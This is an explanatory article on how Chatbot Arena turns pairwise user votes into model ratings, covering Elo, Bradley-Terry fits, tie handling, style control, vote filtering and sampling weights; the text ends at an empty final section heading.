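# How Chatbot Arena computes its ratings: from Elo to Bradley-Terry with confidence intervals

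## The first method: Elo ratings updated after every vote

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. LMSYS Org, a research collective based largely at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in the spring of 2023. In September 2024 LMSYS gave the project its own website (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). The team later formed a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

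Every model on the leaderboard has a rating, called the Arena score, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other. LMSYS first computed the ratings with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players around 1960, and stopped using it in December 2023.

### Battles and votes

The raw data are battles, in which a user types any prompt and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The user can continue the conversation for several turns before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that describes the platform, explains that the site asks for comparisons instead of grades because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to grade on the same scale, but each of them can pick the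 better of two answers.

Votes on pairs of models have to be combined into a ranking, even though some pairs will have been compared rarely or never. Forty models, for example, make 780 possible pairs. In the launch post of 3 May 2023, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that could work with too many models to test every pair, rate a new model after relatively few battles, and put all the models in a single order. They thought Elo was promising on all three counts. Their first leaderboard used 4,700 votes from about a week to rate nine open models, from LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B at 1169 down to StableLM at 858.

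### What a rating gap means

Elo converts two ratings, R_A and R_B, into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. The 400 and the base of 10 are conventions from chess.

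LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 put GPT-4-Turbo first at 1217 and GPT-4-0613, an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4, second at 1153. The exponent is (1153 − 1217)/400 = −0.16, and 10^(−0.16) is about 0.69, so GPT-4-Turbo's predicted win rate against GPT-4-0613 is 1/1.69, or about 59%. Despite the 64-point gap, users would prefer the second-placed model about four times in ten. Even the lowest-rated of the 16 models in that table, at 1016, has a predicted win rate of about 24% against GPT-4-Turbo.

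### The update and the choice of K

In the online version of Elo, ratings change after each battle. Model A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where E_A is the win probability from the formula above and S_A is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a tie. Model B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets the size of the step.

LMSYS set K to 4 and started every model at 1000. Both values appear in its rating script, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the same function from LMSYS's public notebook. The script counts both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each model, so two excellent answers affect the ratings in the same way as two useless ones.

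With K at 4, a win for GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4-0613 at the December ratings would raise its rating by about 1.6 points, and a loss would lower it by about 2.4. A tie would lower it by about 0.4, because the formula predicted a better than even result for GPT-4-Turbo. If GPT-4-Turbo wins 59% of the time, its rating stays the same on average.

Chess federations use much larger values of K, commonly 16 for masters and 32 for novices. A large K lets a rating catch up quickly with an improving player, but it also causes big swings after every game. A small K gives steadier ratings, but a new entrant then needs many games to reach its level. LMSYS tuned K as a compromise between keeping ratings steady and letting new models rise quickly.

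As a rough calculation, suppose a model meets only opponents of its own strength, whose ratings stay fixed. Near equality, the predicted win probability rises by about 0.144 percentage points for each rating point. At K = 4, each new vote therefore removes about 0.6% of the remaining gap between the model's rating and its true level. An old vote's influence fades at the same rate, halving after about 120 further battles, or about 15 at K = 32. GPT-4-Turbo had 7,007 votes in December 2023, and a single chronological pass at K = 4 would have based its rating almost entirely on the last several hundred.

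### Why the order of votes matters

Two models start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. The formula gives each model a 50% chance in the first battle, so the winner gains 16 points and the ratings become 1016 and 984. The lower-rated model wins the second battle. The formula gave it a 45.4% chance, so it gains 32 × 0.546, or about 17.5 points. It ends near 1001.5 and its opponent near 998.5. Their ratings differ only because of the order of the wins, since their records are identical.

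A three-point gap is small, and with K at 4 the same two battles would leave the models less than 0.05 points apart. But the effect adds up over long runs of votes, particularly when a model enters late or its good results are clustered. LMSYS tested this in its notebook by running the same real votes through the function in reverse, a test that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* also describes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first in the original order and OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked first in reverse. The other ratings also changed considerably. Elo is meant to be sensitive to recent results in chess because players improve and decline, but old votes are as informative as new ones for a language model whose weights haven't changed.

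### Averaging over 1,000 orderings

LMSYS first addressed the dependence on vote order by running online Elo from scratch 1,000 times, each time on a randomly ordered sample of the votes. In the script, a model's published rating is the median across the runs. LMSYS described the runs as permutations, but the code draws each sample with replacement and makes it the same size as the original set of votes (a bootstrap). In a typical run, some votes therefore occur more than once and over a third do not occur at all.

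The scores became steady, and LMSYS could still add new models quickly. It took its confidence intervals from the spread of the same 1,000 runs. A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. LMSYS later judged its intervals too wide, because they in effect described a single pass of online Elo, while the leaderboard score was the median of 1,000 passes and much less noisy.

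The mismatch could be large. In the idealized case above, with K fixed at 4, a rating from one pass keeps fluctuating around the true level with a standard deviation of about 19 points, however many votes arrive, because each new vote adds as much noise as the updates remove. An estimate that gave 7,000 votes equal weight would have a standard error of about 4 points. In the December 2023 table, five models, from Claude-2.1 at 1118 to Yi-34B-Chat at 1102, were within 16 points of one another. Intervals as wide as the noise in a single pass could hardly have separated any of them, even where there were enough votes for an equally weighted estimate to do so.

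### *Elo Uncovered*

Researchers at Cohere, a company that builds language models, had meanwhile studied the same weakness in simulations. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) generated the results of 1,000 battles between two models with a known win probability, such as 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6. They then reshuffled those results up to 10,000 times, starting both models at 1400 each time, and tried values of K from 1 to 64.

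Elo ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of battles. When its win rate was near 50%, ratings computed from a single ordering of the battles often failed to separate the models or ranked the weaker one higher, and a higher K made this much worse. Averaging over many orderings removed most of these errors, though using more than about 100 helped little. The paper therefore recommends at least 100 orderings, with a small K for closely matched models and a larger K when one model is clearly better.

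A second experiment shows that K can also be too small. Model A beat model B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A and C never met. With K at 1, the average over 100 orderings put C at 1361 and B at 1343, even though B beat C more often than it lost. With K at 16, the order was correct, with B at 1341 and C at 1333. The paper treats this as a failure of transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. That label is a little misleading, since single-number ratings are always transitive. More likely, B's losses to A lowered its rating, and steps of at most one point were too small for the battles between B and C to restore the order before the data ran out. Averaging does not fix this, because the ratings fall short in much the same way in every ordering.

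The 2023 version checked these results against human judgments of answers to 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL beat a smaller Flan-T5 model 64% of the time and stayed ahead at every setting. Two Dolly models split their comparisons 51% to 49%, and their ratings were volatile when computed from a single ordering. For the 2024 NeurIPS version, Boubdir and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes, choosing pairs of models with at least 300 decisive battles. Claude-1 beat Claude-2.1 in 59% of their battles and stayed ahead across values of K. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 (0314 and 0613) split their battles 51% to 49%, and their ratings were unstable until the researchers averaged over 100 or more orderings.

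Both versions left out ties, which the Arena counts, and most of the tests involved only two or three models, while a real leaderboard compares dozens. The exact thresholds may not apply to the Arena, but the general finding probably does. That would be a problem for a leaderboard, because readers most want to know the order of closely matched models.

### Why LMSYS gave up online Elo

LMSYS still preferred the classical Elo calculation in November 2023 "because of its scalability and interpretability", according to a copy of its leaderboard page on Hugging Face. It changed its mind a month later, but not because Elo had predicted badly. Zheng and colleagues had found at the launch that Elo predicted win rates fairly well, and later work supports them. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested how well different rating methods forecast the next vote, using 1.49 million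 Arena battles among 129 models. They scored the forecasts by a loss, where lower is better and always guessing 50% would score 0.693. Elo scored 0.6607, and a method that kept a separate win rate for every pair of models scored 0.6619.

Tang and colleagues also show that an Elo update is a step of gradient descent. Each vote moves the two ratings in the direction that would have made its result more likely. If the steps shrink as votes accumulate, the ratings approach those from a fit to all the votes at once. The Arena kept the step size, K, at 4, so ratings from a single pass would keep fluctuating around that fit.

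LMSYS gave two reasons for using such a fit directly. First, chess needs an update that organizers around the world can apply game by game, whereas the Arena's votes are all in one place, so LMSYS can recompute every rating at any time. Second, most language models do not change. Online Elo gives old games less weight because a chess player's form changes, but for a fixed model this wastes good data. LMSYS therefore moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one constant strength, and fitted it by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

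The second reason has an exception, which LMSYS pointed out. A company can change the model behind its paid service without notice, and LMSYS can only try to request a specific version. On 27 June 2023 the GPT-4 service switched from version 0314 to 0613, and LMSYS had been pooling the votes for both under one name. When it separated them for the new method, the older version had the higher rating, 1201 against 1152. LMSYS was unsure why. Users may have liked the older version better, but the Arena's visitors and their prompts may also have changed over the summer, and the older version had no battles against the models that joined after July. LMSYS put 0314 back on the site to collect new votes, including votes from direct battles against 0613.

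## The Bradley-Terry model: fitting all the votes at once

The Bradley-Terry model predicts battles with the same curve as Elo and differs only in how it computes the ratings. Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the 1920s to score chess tournaments, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### The model and its likelihood

Each language model i has one fixed strength, β_i. When i meets j,

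P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j)))

The odds of a win are P/(1 − P), and their natural logarithm (the log odds) is β_i − β_j. A difference of 1 gives model i a 73% chance of winning.

For each battle, let p be the probability that the formula gives to the model on the left of the screen, and let y be 1 if the user prefers the left answer and 0 if the user prefers the right. The log-likelihood of the votes is a sum over all battles:

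Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

The best-fitting strengths make this sum as large as possible. If p is 0.9, the battle contributes −0.1 when the left model wins and −2.3 when the right model wins, so a confident wrong prediction lowers the sum much more than a confident correct one. The order of the battles doesn't affect the fit, because a sum is the same in any order.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) writes each battle as a row of numbers with one column per language model. The entry is +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others. The regression finds one coefficient per column, which is that model's strength. The notebook code has no intercept, so neither side of the screen gets a built-in advantage.

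The 2024 paper has a sign error. LMSYS codes a vote as 1 when the user prefers the second model, but the formulas use the probability that the first model wins. Taken literally, they would give the best model the lowest score. The published code does not have this error.

At the best fit, each model's predicted wins across all its battles add up to its actual number of wins. If the ratings stayed fixed at the Bradley-Terry values, each model's Elo updates over the whole record would therefore sum to zero. For the same reason, a model that wins 60% of its battles against strong opponents gets a higher score than one that wins 60% against weak opponents.

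Two models can be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The Arena relies on this heavily. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed 1.37 million votes on 129 models, collected up to September 2024. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had been matched directly.

When LMSYS switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings. The switch mainly made the ratings more stable and improved the confidence intervals.

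### Ties and the 400-point scale

Suppose model A wins 50 battles against model B, loses 30 and ties 20. Ties still count as half a win for each side, so the record becomes 60 to 40. With only two models, the best fit reproduces that record exactly, so P(A beats B) = 0.6. The log odds are ln(60/40), or 0.405. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts the log odds to Arena points and puts A about 70 points ahead.

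The notebook code reaches the same answer with whole numbers. It counts each win twice and each tie once for each side, giving 120 to 80. Arena has described the conversion as multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1000, "a purely cosmetic transformation". That is correct for the notebook because its inputs are +ln 10 and −ln 10 instead of +1 and −1, which divides every coefficient by 2.3. Multiplying the ordinary log odds by 400 would give an incorrect gap of 162 points.

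The treatment of ties affects the size of the gaps. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that the Arena team also suggested dropping ties. That would leave 50 wins to 30 and a gap of 89 points. If A and B tied 60 times in 100 and A won 25 of the other 40, the half-win rule would give a gap of only 35 points, while dropping the ties would still give 89. Because Arena counts a tie as half a win, the "win probability" behind its scores is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie.

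### Why only differences count

As with Elo, the predictions depend only on the differences between models' strengths, so the votes can't determine the overall level, which has to be set separately. The 2024 paper sets the first model's strength to zero, and Ameli and colleagues make the strengths average zero. According to Huang and colleagues, the leaderboard shifts all the scores so that Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, has a score of 1,114.

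The anchor doesn't affect the order of the models or the gaps between their scores. But if new votes showed Mixtral to be weaker than it had seemed, Mixtral would stay at 1,114 and the other scores would rise. Scores from fits with different anchors are not comparable. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the post that released the leaderboard's current code, includes an example with no anchor model in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124, but this doesn't mean it is ten points above Mixtral.

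### Fixed strength and the two versions of GPT-4

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each competitor's strength is fixed, so LMSYS had to score the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately. The March version scored 49 points higher, which implies that it would win about 57% of battles between the two. If LMSYS had kept pooling their votes, the fit would have given both versions a single score that depended on how many votes each had received.

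LMSYS's three possible explanations have different consequences for the method. If users really preferred the March version, splitting the two versions solves the problem. If the Arena's visitors or their prompts changed over the summer, even a model with frozen weights can change in strength, because strength means how often the Arena's users prefer its answers. The March version's lack of battles against newer models could explain the gap only if the Bradley-Terry formula does not hold exactly, because otherwise missing battles would make its score less precise but would not push it up or down.

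The evidence is mixed. LMSYS found almost no difference between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which were rated 1106 and 1112, so a change in the Arena's users could explain the GPT-4 gap only if it affected GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5. The March version of GPT-4 also kept up its win rate in about 1,000 new votes after it returned to the site. Both findings suggest that users really preferred it. But Boubdir and colleagues found a nearly even split in direct battles, which corresponds to a gap of only about 7 points. If they had little more than their minimum of 300 battles, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so chance might explain the discrepancy.

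### When one number per model is not enough

Real win rates may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a problem statisticians call misspecification. The simplest case is a cycle, where model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Giving each model a single score can't reproduce these win rates. If the three pairs meet equally often, each model wins half its battles, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

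If A and C never meet, the same win rates give a different ranking, with A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C. The fit then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. If B and C never meet, C ranks first. When the model is misspecified, the scores depend on which pairs the site shows and how often.

Strengths can also vary with the prompt. In a test for the 2024 paper, LMSYS took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4-0613 and Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4-0613 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. These win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 23 points, though the estimates are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, and the judge was not a human voter. The two models were 84 points apart on the December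 2023 leaderboard, which predicts a 62% win rate and does not match the result on either topic well.

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, as votes accumulate the fitted scores approach those with the smallest average prediction error over a given mix of pairs, where error is measured by negative log-likelihood. The 2024 paper uses a mix in which every pair counts equally, and reweighting the votes is meant to achieve this. The usual large-sample theory also still applies, provided that the confidence intervals use the sandwich variance, a formula that allows for misspecification.

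Misspecification between pairs does not seem to hurt predictions much in practice. In the forecasting test by Tang and colleagues, a separate win rate for every pair did slightly worse than Elo, which has one number per model. Ameli and colleagues tried a milder change, letting the amount of randomness in the results differ from pair to pair, which raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645. This cut the error from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for the fit, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on votes held back for testing. But both tests average over prompts, so neither shows how far a single score can mislead someone with a particular use in mind.

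The 2024 paper also proposes a score that does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula. The score is the average total over every possible route that starts at a reference model, passes through all the other models, and ends at the one being scored. Each step adds the log odds that the next model beats the previous one. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly, every route has the same total, which equals the model's Bradley-Terry strength. If it doesn't, the totals can differ, but the steps between intermediate models cancel in the average because as many routes take them in one direction as in the other. With many models, ranking by this score is close to ranking by each model's average log odds against the rest.

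According to LMSYS, this score remains valid with cycles, ties and win rates that don't follow the logistic curve. But it needs a win rate for every pair of models, and fewer than half the pairs in Ameli and colleagues' data had been compared. The log odds would also be infinite for any pair in which one model won every battle. Arena-Rank instead implements the Bradley-Terry model, along with an extension that allows added terms.

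### Modelling ties separately

About 20% of the votes that Ameli and colleagues studied were ties. They argue that a ranking method should predict ties as an outcome of their own, and they start from a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a threshold, η, which a model's advantage must exceed before users vote for it:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j − η)))

Swapping i and j in the formula gives the probability that j beats i, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When η is zero, the probability of a tie is zero and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry.

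A single threshold for all pairs fitted the Arena's ties badly, so Ameli and colleagues let η differ between pairs, computing it from several numbers per model that describe the model's tendency to tie. With ten such numbers per model, the error in the predicted number of ties per pair fell from 103.5 to 23.1 on the votes used for the fit, and from 67.4 to 32.1 on a held-out tenth of the votes. The paper's claim of a hundredfold improvement appears to refer to each model's overall share of ties in the fitted data, which is easier to predict than the number of ties for each pair.

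Giving each model more numbers helped only up to a point. With twenty per model, the held-out error for ties was 66.4, almost as high as with a single threshold. Even the ten-number version predicted held-out losses somewhat worse, but its improvement on held-out wins was larger.

The rankings hardly changed across the study's 30 variants. Even the two least similar rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.96, so they put about 98% of pairs of models in the same order. The leading models' ranks were especially stable. The half-win rule therefore seems adequate for ranking, but it doesn't predict how often two models' answers will seem equally good.

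### Style control

Because the fit is a regression, LMSYS can add other influences on the vote as extra inputs. In August 2024 it did so for style, after users asked why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The formula becomes

log odds that the left answer wins = β_left − β_right + γ·z

Here z measures how the two answers differ in length (in tokens, the word fragments that language models process) and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each of these four differences has its own coefficient in γ, which the regression estimates together with the strengths. A model's β now describes how it would fare if both answers had the same length and formatting.

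Each measure is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then rescaled to make the coefficients comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and lists had the next largest, at 0.031.

Before style control, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared sixth place. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth and GPT-4o-mini dropped to eleventh.

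The regression can separate style from strength because the same model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often than usual when its answer is unusually long for that matchup, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But a longer answer may also be better. In LMSYS's example, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more likely to be right, so the correction would remove some credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials, which could measure the effect of length directly.

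*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the style correction to emoji and emotional tone. The right correction depends on the task. For models that search the web, the effects of style differed from those in ordinary chat, and in August 2025 the company went back to plain Bradley-Terry as the default for the search leaderboard.

### Battles that begin in a direct chat

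The site also lets users chat with a single model of their choice. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the votes began to count toward the leaderboard. These battles add many votes on longer and harder prompts, more of which involve coding, and each battle starts with an earlier conversation already on the page.

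Arena found two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns. The fits for text, vision, search and documents now include a term for each:

log odds that the left answer wins = β_left − β_right + a·D + b·S

D is 1 for a battle that began in a direct chat and 0 for any other. The formula gives the left answer's chances, so the coefficient a measures the advantage of being on the left when D is 1. S marks whether a model shares a developer with the model that wrote the earlier turns. A natural coding is +1 if only the left model does, −1 if only the right model does, and 0 otherwise. On the text leaderboard, the same regression can include both these terms and the style terms.

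The developer bias is more serious for a ranking than the preference for the left side, which mostly averages out if the two models are equally likely to appear on either side. The developer bias does not average out, because it would more often benefit companies whose models are popular in direct chats.

Neither term covers ties. Users in these battles can skip the vote, and Arena discards skips, so every counted vote is a win for one side. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the gap would stay at about 70 points if the 20 undecided users picked a side at random, but would grow to 89 if they all skipped.

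## Which votes count, and for how much

Arena's scores leave out skipped battles and a tenth or more of the votes that users cast. Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted the remaining votes unequally.

### Repeated prompts

Many users start by greeting the model, and some version of "hi" makes up 2.1% of the data, according to LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* Users also repeat favourite test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", especially when a new model comes out. Many of the repeats come from the same person on the same day.

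These prompts can distort the scores because they reveal little about a model. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 50% of the time on greetings. If a tenth of the prompts are greetings, A's overall win rate is 59%, and its lead drops from 70 points to 63.

In May 2024 the Arena team began limiting how many votes it counts from repeated prompts. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes a cap on the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 in all and mostly greetings. The team kept 25 occurrences of each, which removed about 8.6% of the votes. In July 2025 Arena extended the cap to the most common 0.5% of prompts, and it now discards about 10% of all votes this way. The wider cap removes only slightly more, probably because a small number of greetings account for most of the repetition.

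Many repeated prompts remain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the Arena led by researchers at Cohere, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Arena's cap removes less because it keeps some copies of every common prompt and all copies of rarer ones.

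### Leaked names and misplaced requests

To keep votes blind, LMSYS in 2024 discarded conversations that contained the name of a model or company, such as Claude or OpenAI. This kind of filter can also remove harmless questions about the companies. Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to find conversations in which the user tries to learn a model's identity, for example by asking its name. Arena discards the votes from these conversations, fewer than 4% of the total, along with associated conversations.

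In September 2025, Arena began removing requests for images from the text and vision leaderboards, where the models could not produce any. In October, it removed the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself, since these contain no information about its strength. A new data pipeline in January 2026 applied the filters more consistently to all votes and extended the cap on repeated prompts to the text-to-image and video leaderboards. Rankings barely changed, though Arena warned that scores based on few votes could change more.

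### Anomalous voters

In September 2025 Arena also began discarding the votes of users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", without describing the test. LMSYS had published one in its 2024 paper. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

A vote is 1 if the user prefers the second model in the pair and 0 if the user prefers the first. If 99 of 999 earlier users preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p-value of 100/1000, or 0.1. A small p-value means that few earlier users voted that way.

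One odd vote is weak evidence, so LMSYS combines a user's p-values by Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over the votes. It checks the total at five randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes, so that users can't plan around the checks. After j votes, the threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. LMSYS divides the significance level by five to allow for the five checks. At an overall level of 0.1, the threshold after ten votes is about 35. A vote with a p-value of 0.1 adds 4.6, so eight such votes out of ten are enough to flag the user.

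When votes are only wins and losses, the formula misses many unusual votes. A vote for the first model is scored 0, and since every earlier vote is at least 0, its p-value is always 1 and it adds nothing to the total. Votes for the second model can add to the total, but they must be very unusual for it to reach the threshold. If a user always picks the second model, and only 30% of earlier users preferred it in each pair, the total after 100 votes is about 241, just below the threshold of 243.

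LMSYS tried the test on 25 normal users and 25 it had identified by hand as anomalous because they typed "hi" 100 times or entered gibberish. At the 0.1 level, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of them anomalous. It therefore caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users, which is a true positive rate of 52% as the term is usually defined. LMSYS reported a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged users who were anomalous. LMSYS found that the 12 anomalous users the test missed did not always behave abnormally.

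Half the users in this trial were anomalous, which is unlikely to be true of the site. If the real share were one in twenty and the test's error rates stayed the same, about 60% of the flagged users would be normal. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single normal user whom the test flagged by mistake.

### Which models meet

LMSYS also chooses which votes to collect. In its early data it showed pairs of similar strength more often, because their order was harder to settle. The 2024 paper then proposed an active sampling rule, which makes the probability of showing a pair proportional to

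√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and V is the estimated variance of its result. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. The rule therefore favours the pairs whose confidence intervals would shrink most.

A pair's chance of appearing depends more on how many votes it already has than on how evenly matched its models are. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as a pair with 400. If the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate, an evenly matched pair is only 1.7 times as likely to appear as a pair with a 90% win rate and the same number of votes.

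LMSYS tested the rule by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and simulating new votes from those scores. Estimating the win rates to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with the active rule. Estimating the scores took 17,200 and 16,400 votes, only about 5% fewer with the active rule. The rule targets the win rates of individual pairs, but a model's score combines its results against all its opponents, so extra votes on one neglected pair do little to make the score more precise.

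Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the site used the 2024 sampling rule in practice. That rule would show a leading model less often once it had plenty of votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives public models a "typically uniform" chance of appearing, but Arena raises that chance for new and leading models, partly to improve users' experience. The policy also requires a public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for two public models.

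### Reweighting

Reweighting is meant to stop these choices from affecting the scores. If the site shows a pair with probability P, each vote on that pair gets a weight of 1/P, and the fit maximizes

Σ (1/P) [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

The term in brackets is the same as in the ordinary log-likelihood. A pair that appears ten times as often gets ten times as many votes, but each vote counts a tenth as much, so on average every pair has the same influence.

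In the cycle from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Suppose the site collects 1,000 votes on A against B, 1,000 on B against C, and only 100 on A against C. Without weights, the best fit puts A about 53 points above B and B about 53 points above C, because the many votes for A over B and B over C outweigh the few for C over A. With weights, each vote on A against C counts ten times as much as a vote on either other pair, and all three models get the same score.

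Now suppose that A beats C 69.2% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the other two win rates. One set of scores then fits all three pairs, and with enough votes the estimates converge to those scores under any weighting. Reweighting corrects a bias only when the model is misspecified. Otherwise it makes the scores noisier, because it gives more weight to pairs with few votes.

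The 2024 paper presents reweighting as part of the method, but the leaderboard probably did not use it until July 2025. A copy of LMSYS's notebook from August 2024, in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, contains a fitting function that accepts weights but applies none by default. When LMArena released its new ranking code, it listed reweighting among the upgrades of "the past few months" over the old version. However, Arena's July 2025 changelog calls the reweighting scheme "improved", which may mean that an earlier scheme was already in use. The July 2025 scheme weights battles by how often they appear in the data, instead of by the site's intended probability of showing them.

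### How much the weights matter

In November 2026, Sargent, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of weights under several sampling rules in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They used real answers from ten language models to about 64,000 prompts, with a reward model (an AI system that scores answers) standing in for the voters. Because they could compare every pair of models on every prompt, they knew the correct Bradley-Terry scores. They then ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 battles each and counted how often 90% confidence intervals contained the true differences between scores.

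Under the Arena's 2024 sampling rule, the intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time for the worst of the 45 pairs, with or without weights. Chance alone could produce that small shortfall in the worst of 45 results. Weights made no difference because the rule keeps the number of votes per pair nearly equal.

The second rule was a variant of the Arena's 2025 policy, which triples the weight of each model in the top 30%, so a pair of top models is nine times as likely to come up as a pair of lower-ranked ones. The worst coverage fell to 72% without reweighting but was again 88% with it. A more extreme rule, which drew most battles from the five leading models, cut coverage without reweighting to 40%, and reweighting again restored it to 88%.

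If the site sampled roughly this way before July 2025 and did not reweight, some of its intervals were probably too narrow. The size of the error is harder to judge on the real site because it had many more models and human voters. The simulations also chose a pair at random in a tenth of battles, so every pair kept appearing.

Arena's 2026 policy says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This can't hold if the statistical model is misspecified and some pairs of chatbots never meet, because those pairs have no votes to reweight. Ameli and colleagues' data showed many such pairs, partly because a new chatbot cannot meet one that has already left the site.

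Sargent and colleagues assume that every pair of models has some minimum chance of appearing. They also prove that if a pair's chance shrinks to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate its win rate with the usual precision. Arena's claim is reasonable for pairs that meet regularly and whose votes come from a stable mix of prompts. But the mix changes, as it did when Arena added votes from direct chats in 2026, and weighting by pair does not correct for that.

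### Unequal sampling and data

Singh and colleagues studied about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers had submitted models to the Arena on Cohere's behalf, and the group began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of those models.

From January to March 2025, some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily share was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. LMArena confirmed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the user experience. Reweighting, which followed within a few months, can correct much of the effect on scores where pairs of models still face each other in battles.

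Weighting the votes can't correct an advantage that developers gain from the data itself. Developers receive the prompts that users send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of that disagreement is about whether open-weight models count as open, since the study's shares for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

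To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, though its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the Arena. The gain may not be the same size there, but the experiment suggests that developers can tune models to the kinds of prompts Arena users write.

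### Models that leave the site

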